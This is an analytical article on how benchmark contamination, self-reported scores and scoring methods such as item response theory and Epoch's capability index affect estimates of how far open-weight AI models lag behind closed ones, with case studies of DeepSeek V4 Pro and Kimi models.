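Rerunning a public test reveals none of these problems. New questions would expose leaked answers. A tester needs a different test of the same skill to detect training on imitations of the questions, so *Soft Contamination* recommends reporting a control benchmark next to each target benchmark. A general focus on testable tasks in training would show up only in comparisons of real work.

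### Leaked answers in SWE-bench Verified

Some of the best evidence of leaked answers concerns closed models. OpenAI became suspicious of SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's researchers considered almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the bug report did not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered roughly which later version of the software had introduced the parameter.

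OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 could see the human fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to try different ways of getting a model to reproduce what it had memorized. Another model judged how much task-specific information each answer contained. For the strongest cases, a further check made sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

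For some tasks, all three models reproduced the human-written fix or exact details of the bug report. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identification number. Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment that a programmer had written in the code.

OpenAI found that contamination affects models from three closed developers, but it did not test any open-weight models or estimate how many points the leaks added to a typical score. Its results therefore can't show whether contamination makes the gap look larger or smaller.

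Leaked answers matter most among the leading models, because many of the tasks they still fail are faulty. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). For example, some tests required a function name that the bug report never mentioned. If nobody could pass the faulty tasks without inside knowledge, a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so remembering a few fixes could determine which model ranked first.

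OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because leaks there were rarer and less severe. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken and withdrew the recommendation. By then the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### The 17-benchmark analysis

Ihle used eight private benchmarks and nine public ones, with most of the data coming from Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub. For most benchmarks, he set a threshold at every five percentage points. Each data point is the time from when a closed model first crossed a threshold to when an open-weight model did. If the same two models were first at several thresholds on one benchmark, he counted the pair only once. This produced about 110 data points.

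A single release can catch up with several earlier models at once, which gives several measurements of the lag. One reader asked what would happen if DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, had scored 40% or 52% in an official run of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. It would have caught up with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 after five months, and with Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro after eight or nine months. Ihle agreed that both lags would probably count, although V4 Pro itself would have been only about five months behind.

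Ihle's figures therefore measure how long gaps lasted before an open-weight model closed them. They will usually be longer than a lag calculated by comparing only the new model's score with closed models' past scores. The method is fair for comparing different periods, or public tests with private ones, but its 8 to 10 months is not comparable with a developer's claim about the gap on the day of release.

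On both public and private tests, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Ihle takes the similar trends in two separate sets of benchmarks as a sign that the change is real. Restricting the analysis to Chinese open-weight models made little difference to the lag after July 2024.

#### Missing models and an AI judge

The method works best if every benchmark has scores for every important model, but few do. If a tester skips an open-weight model that would have crossed a threshold, the lag is measured to a later model that crosses it, and looks too long. Skipping a closed model can make the measurement start too late, so the lag looks too short.

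Ihle rejected data points where a missing model would probably have changed the result significantly. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, made the initial judgements and gave a reason for each. Ihle overruled some of them, each time accepting a data point that Opus had rejected.

This choice could have lengthened the private lag, because private benchmarks often cover open-weight models poorly. A reader pointed out that METR had last tested a Chinese model in November 2025, and that the latest Chinese model tested on ARC-AGI-2 dated from January 2026. Ihle published his data, code and Opus's reasons, so other researchers can check how much the lags change under a stricter rule.

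#### The winner's curse

The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run, a problem known as the winner's curse. Suppose the threshold is 70% and several models have a true score of 68%, with a standard error of two points. Each has a 16% chance of crossing by luck. If five of these models are closed and two are open-weight, the chance that at least one crosses is 58% for the closed group and 29% for the open-weight group.

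The start date set by the closed group will therefore tend to be too early, which makes the lag look longer. Ihle acknowledges this problem but did not correct for it. The problem may be worse on some private tests. ARC Prize runs each model only once, and *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of the ARC-AGI-2 set it uses as 120 tasks. A score near 50% on that many tasks has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points.

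### Who ran the benchmarks

Ihle's article includes an audit of where the scores came from. Opus wrote it after researching each benchmark online, and Ihle edited it lightly.

| Benchmark | Access | Who ran the tests | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME | Public | Epoch AI | None noted |
| Aider Polyglot | Public | Its creator, plus outside submissions | Settings vary by model |
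| Humanity's Last Exam | Public | Its creators, plus scores added by hand | Open-weight crossings rely on self-reported scores |
| MMLU-Pro | Public | Its creators, plus outside submissions | No single tester |
| Terminal-Bench | Public | Outside submissions | Harnesses vary |
| GSM8K, MMLU | Public | Mostly the models' developers | Prompts vary |
| WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR time horizons | Private | Each benchmark's creator | None noted |
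| FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4 | Private | Epoch AI | OpenAI has access to most problems |
| ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 | Private | ARC Prize | Questions go to outside services |
| FictionLiveBench | Private | One website | Grading method is undocumented |

A single organisation ran all the models on each of the eight private benchmarks, but on only three of the nine public ones. Ihle's comparison of public and private benchmarks is therefore partly a comparison of self-reported and independent scores.

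Self-reported scores most directly affect Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Epoch's data had almost no Chinese open-weight models for this test, so Ihle added five scores from developers and other public sources. Every open-weight model that stopped a clock on this benchmark did so with one of those self-reported scores, while the closed models' scores came mostly from the official leaderboard. An overstatement of five points, the average in Donahue's matched pairs, equals the distance between one threshold and the next. It could stop a clock one release too early and make the public lag look too short.

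The self-reported scores on MMLU and GSM8K probably matter less for the current estimate. MMLU is nearly solved, and Ihle included it mainly to cover earlier years. Recalculating the public lag from only the three benchmarks that Epoch ran itself would be a simple check on the effect of self-reporting. If the public lag stayed at 4 to 6 months, self-reporting could not explain why the private lag is longer.

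### Does a longer private lag mean training for the test?

There is good reason to suspect that open-weight developers train more for public tests. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that developers now do much of their training in environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic marking. Leading American companies pay very high prices for new environments, and other companies, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. Lambert argues that Chinese developers can keep up on any test in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index if someone can build a matching environment for it.

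Lambert also presumes that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks, because they want to appear close behind the best closed models. He rejects the idea that overfitting explains their success, though, and calls their models "genuinely strong". The models are far behind on a few unusual tests, including WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, but do unexpectedly well on many others.

The research firm SemiAnalysis had a similar experience with Kimi K3, described in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). They found that K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on the public tests they selected, but they still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to how easily developers can build training environments that mimic public tests. Their preference is weak evidence about training, since good software around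 a model can make it more useful even if the model is no better.

The lag could also be longer on private tests because they measure different skills. They include research-level mathematics, abstract puzzles and very long stories, while many of the public ones resemble school or university exams. An open-weight model could do worse on unfamiliar puzzles because it is less capable, even if its developer had not trained it for any exam. Ihle grouped the benchmarks by skill and found the longest lag in reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private, so he could not separate the two explanations.

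Ihle also warns that hosting faults may lengthen the lag on private tests. These explanations could all be true, and nobody has measured how much each contributes to the roughly four-month difference.

A better experiment would compare scores on public and private questions from the same benchmark, with the same provider for both. Suppose closed models score two points lower on the private questions and open-weight models score six points lower. If the private questions are as hard as the public ones, the extra four points suggest that open-weight models benefited more from leaked answers. ARC Prize tracks the difference between scores on its public and private tasks, and for ARC-AGI-2 it accepts outside submissions only if the two scores differ by no more than three points.

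But even this experiment would not detect training on imitations, which can raise scores on both sets. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this has already happened with the first two ARC-AGI tests, whether or not developers intended it. In one run, Google's closed model Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the numbers in a puzzle by the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to them, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours. This suggests that Google's training data included many ARC-AGI tasks, though they could all have been public ones.

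Closed developers have also openly trained on ARC-AGI. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet said OpenAI had trained its o3 system on the public training tasks before it scored 75.7% on the semi-private set. The rules allowed this because those tasks exist to teach the format. However, a high score on a private test doesn't prove that a model had no earlier training on that kind of task.

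### Closed developers' access to private tests

Some closed developers may have an advantage on private tests because they have seen the questions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the 300 problems it first commissioned. OpenAI can see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch withholds. Epoch cannot share the problems and solutions with other developers unless OpenAI agrees in writing.

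The Decoder reports that OpenAI agreed verbally not to train on the FrontierMath materials. Outsiders can't verify that it has kept the agreement. A developer could also benefit without training on the problems, for instance by using them to decide which version of a model to release. If OpenAI's scores are too high, its models appear to have reached FrontierMath thresholds earlier than they did, which makes open-weight models' lag look longer than it is.

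OpenAI's access to FrontierMath is unlikely to explain all of closed models' lead on the benchmark. The top model in June 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic does not have the access OpenAI has. Researchers could test whether this access affects open models' measured lag by excluding OpenAI's models from the FrontierMath data and measuring from when another closed developer's model first reached a given score.

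The concern about ARC-AGI is weaker. Ihle argues in an audit that only closed developers could collect the private questions, because they receive them through their own services, while open-weight models run on other companies' servers. But ARC Prize also sends the questions to open-weight developers that run their own service, and it requires every provider to agree not to keep them.

### Can outsiders trust a private test?

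Keeping questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking them. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) points out that without access to the tasks and test details, it is harder to work out why a score changed. Even when the questions are secret, developers can still test many versions privately and publish only the best result.

The organisation that runs a private test may also have a conflict of interest. Truong and colleagues give the example of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers and ranks models on its own private tests. If the training data resembles the test questions, Scale AI's customers could gain an advantage even if nobody intends it.

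FrontierMath, a respected private test, contained far more errors than Epoch AI had assumed. Epoch's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the final share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June.

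| Problem set | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Ihle published his analysis two weeks before the corrected version came out, so two of his eight private benchmarks used the faulty problems. Such errors can shrink the point gap between models. Suppose one model solves 80% of sound problems and another solves 60%, and neither gets credit for a faulty one. With 42% of the problems faulty, they would score about 46% and 35%, and the gap would fall from 20 points to about 12.

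The errors probably affect the lag in months less. If they lower every model's score by the same proportion, an open-weight model still matches the same older closed model, and the time between their releases stays the same. Epoch found that scores rose across the board on the corrected version but the ranking of models stayed similar, which fits this explanation. Individual data points could still move, because a model may now cross a threshold it narrowly missed before.

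Public tests also contain many errors, as OpenAI found when it reviewed SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. But anyone can look for errors in a public test, whereas the public could examine only 12 sample problems from FrontierMath. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping questions and answers private but publishing what a test is meant to measure, how it is scored and the evidence that it works. That would help outsiders judge whether a private test suits their purpose, but independent reviewers would still need confidential access to the questions to find errors in the answer key.

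## How scores are converted into months

To convert benchmark scores into a lag in months, an analyst places all the models on one capability scale, then finds when closed models reached the open-weight model's current level. If a developer overstates every score by five points, the estimated lag shrinks by roughly one or two months. The analyst's choices can affect the estimate just as much.

### Putting models on one scale

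CAISI uses the simplest version of item response theory, which gives each model one number and each question another. The chance that a model solves a question is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where p is the probability of success, θ is the model's capability and δ is the question's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. For its chart of American and Chinese models, CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, looking for the capabilities and difficulties that best matched which questions each model had solved.

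CAISI presents the results on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. Each additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a question (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), so 400 points multiplies them by about ten. CAISI put GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 14 times V4 Pro's, so it should solve about 93% of the questions on which V4 Pro has an even chance.

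CAISI's formula assumes that all questions separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) relaxes this by giving each benchmark a slope. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

σ(α<sub>b</sub>[C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>])

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35.

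CAISI's method requires a result for every question, which developers rarely publish, so CAISI runs the tests itself. Epoch's method requires only the overall percentage for each benchmark, so it can include scores from developers' announcements.

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is a weighted average in which knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter. A five-point rise on a test with a 10% weight adds half a point to the index, whether the model went from 50% to 55% or from 90% to 95%. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the average doesn't adjust for difficulty, and it works only if every model takes the same tests. For charts over time, the company now uses a separate Progress Index, which its *AI Trends* describes as an item response theory estimate across its evaluations.

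### Reading a lag off the scale

The best closed-model score rises only when a new release sets a record, and an open-weight model's score usually falls between two records, so analysts have to decide which date to count from. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, for example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That is between GPT-5 (150.0, released on 7 August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.4, released on 18 November 2025). If no other closed model set a record between those two, the lag ranges from five months, counted from Gemini 3 Pro's release, to more than eight, counted from GPT-5's.

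| Way of reading the lag | Date counted from | Lag of Kimi K2.6 at release (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the last record-holder it beat | 7 August 2025 | 8.4 |
| Straight line between the two closed models | About 24 September 2025 | 6.8 |
| Release of the first closed model to match or beat it | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 |
| Gap in points divided by the frontier's pace | None | 5.3 |

The third rule is common. Raschka uses it, and so does *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a tracker based on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The tracker's lags for 23 record-setting open-weight releases range from 2.2 to 9.8 months. The rule is easy to check because it compares two actual products, but a tiny change in score can move the lag by months. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 149.9, GPT-5 would have been the first closed model to beat it, and Kimi K2.6's lag would have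 been 8.4 months instead of 5.0.

The second rule, interpolation, removes this jump by assuming that closed models improved steadily between releases. Nobody could use a closed model with 151.6 points in September 2025, so the interpolated date doesn't correspond to any product. The date may still be the better guide to how far behind a developer's methods are.

The last row uses the pace of the whole frontier. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. On 20 April, GPT-5.4 Pro led Kimi K2.6 by 6.1 points, or 5.3 months at that pace. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which increased the gap to 7.8 points and the lag to 6.6 months. Under the other three rules, the lag grew by only three days.

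CAISI also fits a straight trend line to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, roughly eight months. Because each line draws on many releases, one lucky score affects the result less than it would in a comparison of two models. But this is the typical lag, and a particular release can be well above or below its line. If the lines have different slopes, the lag also depends on the level at which the analyst measures it.

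Ihle's threshold method in *How far behind are open models* usually gives longer lags than any of these.

### What five points are worth

CAISI has not published an estimate of how many months an overstated score corresponds to, but one can be made from its figures. It found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out about eight months before GPT-5.5. If GPT-5 also scores 800, the closed frontier rose by 460 points in those eight months, or about 57 points a month.

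If a developer reports 75% for a model whose true score is 70%, the reported odds are 3.00 and the true odds are 2.33, a ratio of 1.29. The overstatement equals 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(1.29), or about 44 points, a gain that took closed models 0.8 months.

The same gain of five percentage points converts into more months near the top of a test. Reporting 95% instead of 90% halves the model's apparent error rate and raises the implied odds of a correct answer from 9:1 to 19:1. That is a difference of about 130 points, or 2.3 months.

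This arithmetic assumes that all the questions on a test are equally hard. On real tests, a somewhat better model gains little on questions that are already easy for it or far too hard, so adding five points to the score takes a larger rise in capability. The last column of the table shows the effect for a test where a model's odds of answering correctly are ten times as high on half the questions as on a question of medium difficulty, and one-tenth as high on the other half.

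| True score and reported score | Scale points, all questions equally hard | Months | Months, half easy and half hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 35 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 70% and 75% | 44 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 80% and 85% | 61 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 90% and 95% | 130 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

The simplification therefore understates the effect of inflated scores, especially in the middle of the range. CAISI's own results support this. If each of its five fields counts equally, and each benchmark counts equally within its field, GPT-5.5 averages about 83% on CAISI's nine tests and V4 Pro about 63%. That gap of 20 percentage points corresponds to 460 points on the scale, or 23 points per percentage point. If V4 Pro's scores were five percentage points too high on all nine tests, the scale would overstate its capability by about 115 points, or two months.

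The 2.3-month error is a risk when the lag is estimated from one nearly solved test. Inflation on a single test changes a combined estimate much less. GPQA Diamond has a tenth of the weight in CAISI's set, so five extra points there raise the average by half a point, or about 0.2 months. In CAISI's version of item response theory, a model's capability estimate depends only on its weighted total of correct answers, so it doesn't matter whether the five points come at 70% or at 90%.

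These conversions also assume that closed models improved at a constant pace, but they did not. CAISI gave Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a score of 999. Based on that score, the frontier rose by about 33 points a month in the six months after GPT-5 and by about 100 points a month in the next two and a half months. At the slower pace, 44 points equal 1.3 months, and at the faster pace they equal 0.4 months. The slower pace is more relevant to V4 Pro because closed models were just above V4 Pro's level during that period.

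As with the gap in points, most of the error cancels if both sides overstate equally.

### Why Epoch AI reports 8 points as four months

Epoch AI reports an average gap of 8 ECI points and an average lag of four months for January to late May 2026, but these figures seem inconsistent. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes almost seven months to rise by 8 points. Epoch compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

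Most of the discrepancy comes from how Epoch decided whether an open-weight model had caught up. For each day in the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test significance, it resampled its benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. If the open-weight model beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch counted it as having plausibly caught up.

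An open-weight model can therefore count as caught up under this rule while it is probably still the weaker of the two. If it must instead have the higher estimated score, the lag is six months. The lenient rule thus shortens the lag by two months, which is equivalent to a little over 2 ECI points at the frontier's usual pace. Epoch calculated the 8-point gap directly from the estimated scores, so that figure includes no such allowance.

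The remaining difference, between six months and almost seven, is too small to need a special explanation. Epoch's 90% interval for the gap runs from 7 to 11 points, and 7 points would take six months at the average pace since 2024. The pace in the relevant months could also have differed from that average.

Under the 5% rule, poorer data make the lag look shorter, because an open-weight model counts as level with a frontier model if it trails by less than about 1.6 standard errors. If the standard error of the difference between the two models is 1.5 ECI points, the open-weight model can be 2.5 points behind, or about two months, and still count as level. If testers have run fewer benchmarks and the standard error is 3 points, the allowance doubles to about four months. New open-weight models often have few scores, so the rule is likely to understate their lag the most.

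The rule identifies the most recent closed model that the open-weight model could plausibly match. That may suit a defender who wants to be cautious, but the six-month figure is a better estimate of the average lag. It is also more comparable with estimates from Raschka and others who compare scores without allowing for error.

Epoch AI used a similar allowance in its earlier estimate, from October 2025. It counted DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, as having caught up with GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months. The average lag from January 2023 to October 2025 was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, though Epoch gives it as three months in its headline. The average gap in scores was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

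Epoch's October and May estimates give little evidence that the lag changed, although Epoch described it as slightly longer in May. The May estimate of four months is well inside the October interval. Epoch also changed how it calculated the average. In October, it averaged the distance between the closed and open-weight lines over levels of capability, while in May it averaged over calendar days. A long wait for open-weight models to match one level of capability, such as GPT-4's, therefore affects the two averages differently.

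The May figure is still Epoch's latest general estimate, since the one that Epoch AI published in October 2026 covers only cyber capability.

Epoch AI has also used the index to compare countries and found a much longer lag. Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. One reason for the difference is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model that Epoch rated as level with the best closed model for part of 2024. It brought the open-weight lag close to zero during that period but did not reduce China's lag.

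### How much of the index comes from developers

CAISI and Artificial Analysis run the tests behind their scales themselves, so a developer's inflated score can't enter them directly. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists the ECI's sources as Epoch's own runs, results from benchmarks' creators and independent leaderboards, and, for a set of older benchmarks, scores from developers' model cards and technical reports. The *FAQ* doesn't give the share that comes from developers. About half of the Epoch scores in Donahue's data came from developers, but the ECI's share may be different.

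The effect of an overstatement depends on the benchmark's slope. Reporting 75% instead of 70% adds 1.2 ECI points on a test as steep as ARC-AGI and 3.1 on one as shallow as WeirdML, or about 1.0 and 2.7 months at 14 points a year. If developers supplied half of a model's scores and overstated them all by that much, the model's estimated lag would be too short by roughly 0.5 to 1.3 months. The error is probably smaller for recent models, because Epoch used developers' scores mainly for older benchmarks.

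Selective publication is harder to correct. Item response theory adjusts for the difficulty of the tests a model has taken, so a developer gains nothing by reporting only easy ones. But the method cannot detect when a developer leaves out tests on which its model did unusually badly for its overall level. Epoch acknowledges the problem and says that its own runs and independent leaderboards reduce it, since those results are published whatever the outcome. These results help most when a model has many of them. Epoch includes a model once it has four scores between 10% and 90%, and with so few, one or two selectively reported scores could noticeably raise its index.

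Epoch AI's *Overview* discloses that Google DeepMind, a closed developer, funded the paper that introduced the index's method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and that members of DeepMind's safety team worked on it. Epoch retains full rights over the index and has published the code, so outsiders can test whether removing developers' scores changes the lag.

### Few releases, solved tests and changing scales

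Only a few of the models on a capability scale determine the lag. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, while the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Every open-weight model that reached GPT-4's level in that period was therefore measured against the same release date. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 three months later, all those lags would have been three months shorter without any improvement in the open-weight models.

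Missing models cause similar errors. In October 2025, Epoch had too few results to score gpt-oss-120b or MiniMax-M2, so it warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was. In May 2026, it warned that missing closed models could have the opposite effect, because leading developers do not always release their most capable systems and the index can't include a model without enough public results.

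Benchmarks also tend to become saturated, meaning that top models all score near the maximum. Epoch AI estimates that this usually happens within one to three years. Mathematics makes up a fifth of CAISI's weighting, but V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on all three mathematics tests and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. Those tests therefore add little information about which model is better at harder mathematics, and the other four fields determine most of the lag.

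Replacing old tests with hard new ones creates the reverse problem for older models. The tracker by yaroslavvb scores models from 2023 with the tests in the June 2026 index. These models all do badly on those tests, so their order is partly noise. In the raw data, a small model, Solar Mini, ranks above clearly stronger open-weight models of the time, so the tracker leaves it out. Cloutier and colleagues consider it a mistake to measure all historical models with a single set of benchmarks, because each test reflects the period in which it was designed.

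Artificial Analysis introduced five versions of its index between January and October 2026 (4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 5.0), and none of the tests in the January version remains in its original form. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained in June that it had removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, because the test no longer separated the leading models. It also gave more weight to agentic tasks. Each change may improve the index, but gaps measured with different versions are not comparable.

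Item response theory reduces this problem by linking old and new benchmarks through models tested on both, but the links change as results come in. Epoch recalculates the whole index each time, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. In the October 2025 data, OpenAI's closed o3 scored 144.2 points and the open-weight Kimi K2 from July 2025 scored 134.8. By May 2026, their scores were 147.3 and 140.6. The gap had shrunk from 9.3 points to 6.7, a reduction equal to more than two months of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

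The published intervals cover only part of this uncertainty. Epoch's resampling in May accounted for chance variation in which scores the index contained, but it could not account for tests that did not yet exist. Epoch's *Domain-specific ECI* shows how much the choice of tests matters by estimating models' capability from benchmarks in a single field, such as software engineering or mathematics. A model that specialises in one field can have quite different lags on that field's scale and on the general index, and its general lag depends on how many tests from each field the index contains.

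## Claimed and measured lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Between April and July 2026, three Chinese companies released open-weight models whose published scores or claims put them less than three months behind the best closed models. Independent estimates of their lag range from about one month to more than eight. When outsiders reran the developers' tests, they mostly got the same scores. The longer estimates come almost entirely from different tests, although GLM-5.2's coding scores may also be questionable.

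Unless stated otherwise, each lag here is the time between the release of the first closed model that matched or beat the open-weight model's score and the developer's announcement of the open-weight model.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI inferred a two-month lag from DeepSeek's reported scores, based on comparisons with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Those models were 1.6 and 2.6 months old when DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. In CAISI's own tests, V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was 8.5 months old at the time of that release. The table shows CAISI's results on the nine tests it ran.

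| Field | Test | V4 Pro (%) | Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Software | PortBench | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 92 | 100 |
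| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | 99 |

In CAISI's runs, V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, and is one point behind on GPQA Diamond. These science and mathematics results are consistent with DeepSeek's report. V4 Pro is five points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified and 14 to 17 points behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI noted that DeepSeek's report didn't include the last three tests.

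CAISI gives each of the five fields equal weight. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only test in their field, so each gets a fifth of the total weight. PortBench gets a tenth. Together, these three of the nine tests make up half the total weight.

| Tests included | V4 Pro behind Opus 4.6 (points) | V4 Pro behind GPT-5.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 7.7 | 20.0 |
| Without CTF-Archive-Diamond | 6.1 | 15.3 |
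| Without PortBench | 6.6 | 17.3 |
| Without ARC-AGI-2 | 5.3 | 16.8 |
| Without all three | 0.6 | 4.8 |

V4 Pro stays at least five points behind Opus 4.6 whichever test is removed, so no single test explains its poor showing. Without all three, the two models are practically level, as DeepSeek's scores suggest. CAISI's capability scale is not a simple average, so these figures don't convert directly into months, but they show that the disagreement comes mainly from those three tests.

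#### Is V4 Pro really level with GPT-5?

The eight-month figure depends on the comparison with GPT-5, which does not appear in CAISI's table for V4 Pro. CAISI published scores for GPT-5 in December 2025, in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. Four of the tests in that evaluation were also used for V4 Pro, which scored higher than GPT-5 on all four, by 11 points on SWE-bench Verified, 3 on GPQA Diamond, 4 on SMT and 5 on OTIS-AIME.

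V4 Pro probably beat GPT-5 on ARC-AGI-2 too. CAISI measured 46% for V4 Pro, and in an example that a reader put to Ihle, an official score of 40% was enough to pass even GPT-5 Pro. However, CAISI averages the tasks differently from the official method. If the two models are level overall, GPT-5 must have made up the difference mainly on PortBench and the cyber tests, but neither report gives scores for both models on those. CAISI may also have rerun GPT-5 with a newer set-up, which would make the December scores out of date.

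Epoch AI's index supports CAISI's result, which makes this problem less serious. In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI gave V4 Pro 149.2 points and GPT-5 150.0. GPT-5 was the first closed model to reach V4 Pro's level on that scale, so the lag is again 8.5 months. Epoch's set of tests is different from CAISI's and larger, and some of the scores come from developers.

Epoch's figure is uncertain because the 90% interval for V4 Pro's score runs from 147.5 to 151.2 points. The first closed model to match it would be Gemini 3 Pro at the top of that range, for a lag of 5.2 months, or o3-pro at the bottom, for a lag of 10.4 months. Even the shorter lag is well above two months.

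V4 Pro was also not the best open-weight model on Epoch's scale when it came out. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days earlier, and Epoch AI gave it 151.0 points, for a lag of 5.0 months. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored higher than V4 Pro too. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but stronger ones that it had not evaluated may exist. Using V4 Pro's lag for open-weight models in general therefore overstates their lag by more than three months on Epoch's scale.

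### The same pattern in 2025

Earlier DeepSeek models had also shown V4 Pro's profile of strong science and mathematics with weaker agentic work. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, announced CAISI's first report on DeepSeek, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

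CAISI found a similar split in Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released on 6 November 2025. According to CAISI, it was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1.

| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1 | 91.8 | +1.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.3 | 89.8 | −0.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 83.8 | 86.9 | −3.1 |
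| MMMLU (multilingual knowledge) | 83.2 | 87.7 | −4.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 56.2 | 63.0 | −6.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 84.3 | 91.9 | −7.6 |
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 50.5 | 65.6 | −15.1 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 40.0 | 73.5 | −33.5 |

The gap is widest on Cybench, a public test that developers could have prepared for, so training for public tests can't fully explain why open-weight models look better on some tests than on others. These models seem to have been either weak at agentic work or poorly suited to the common harness.

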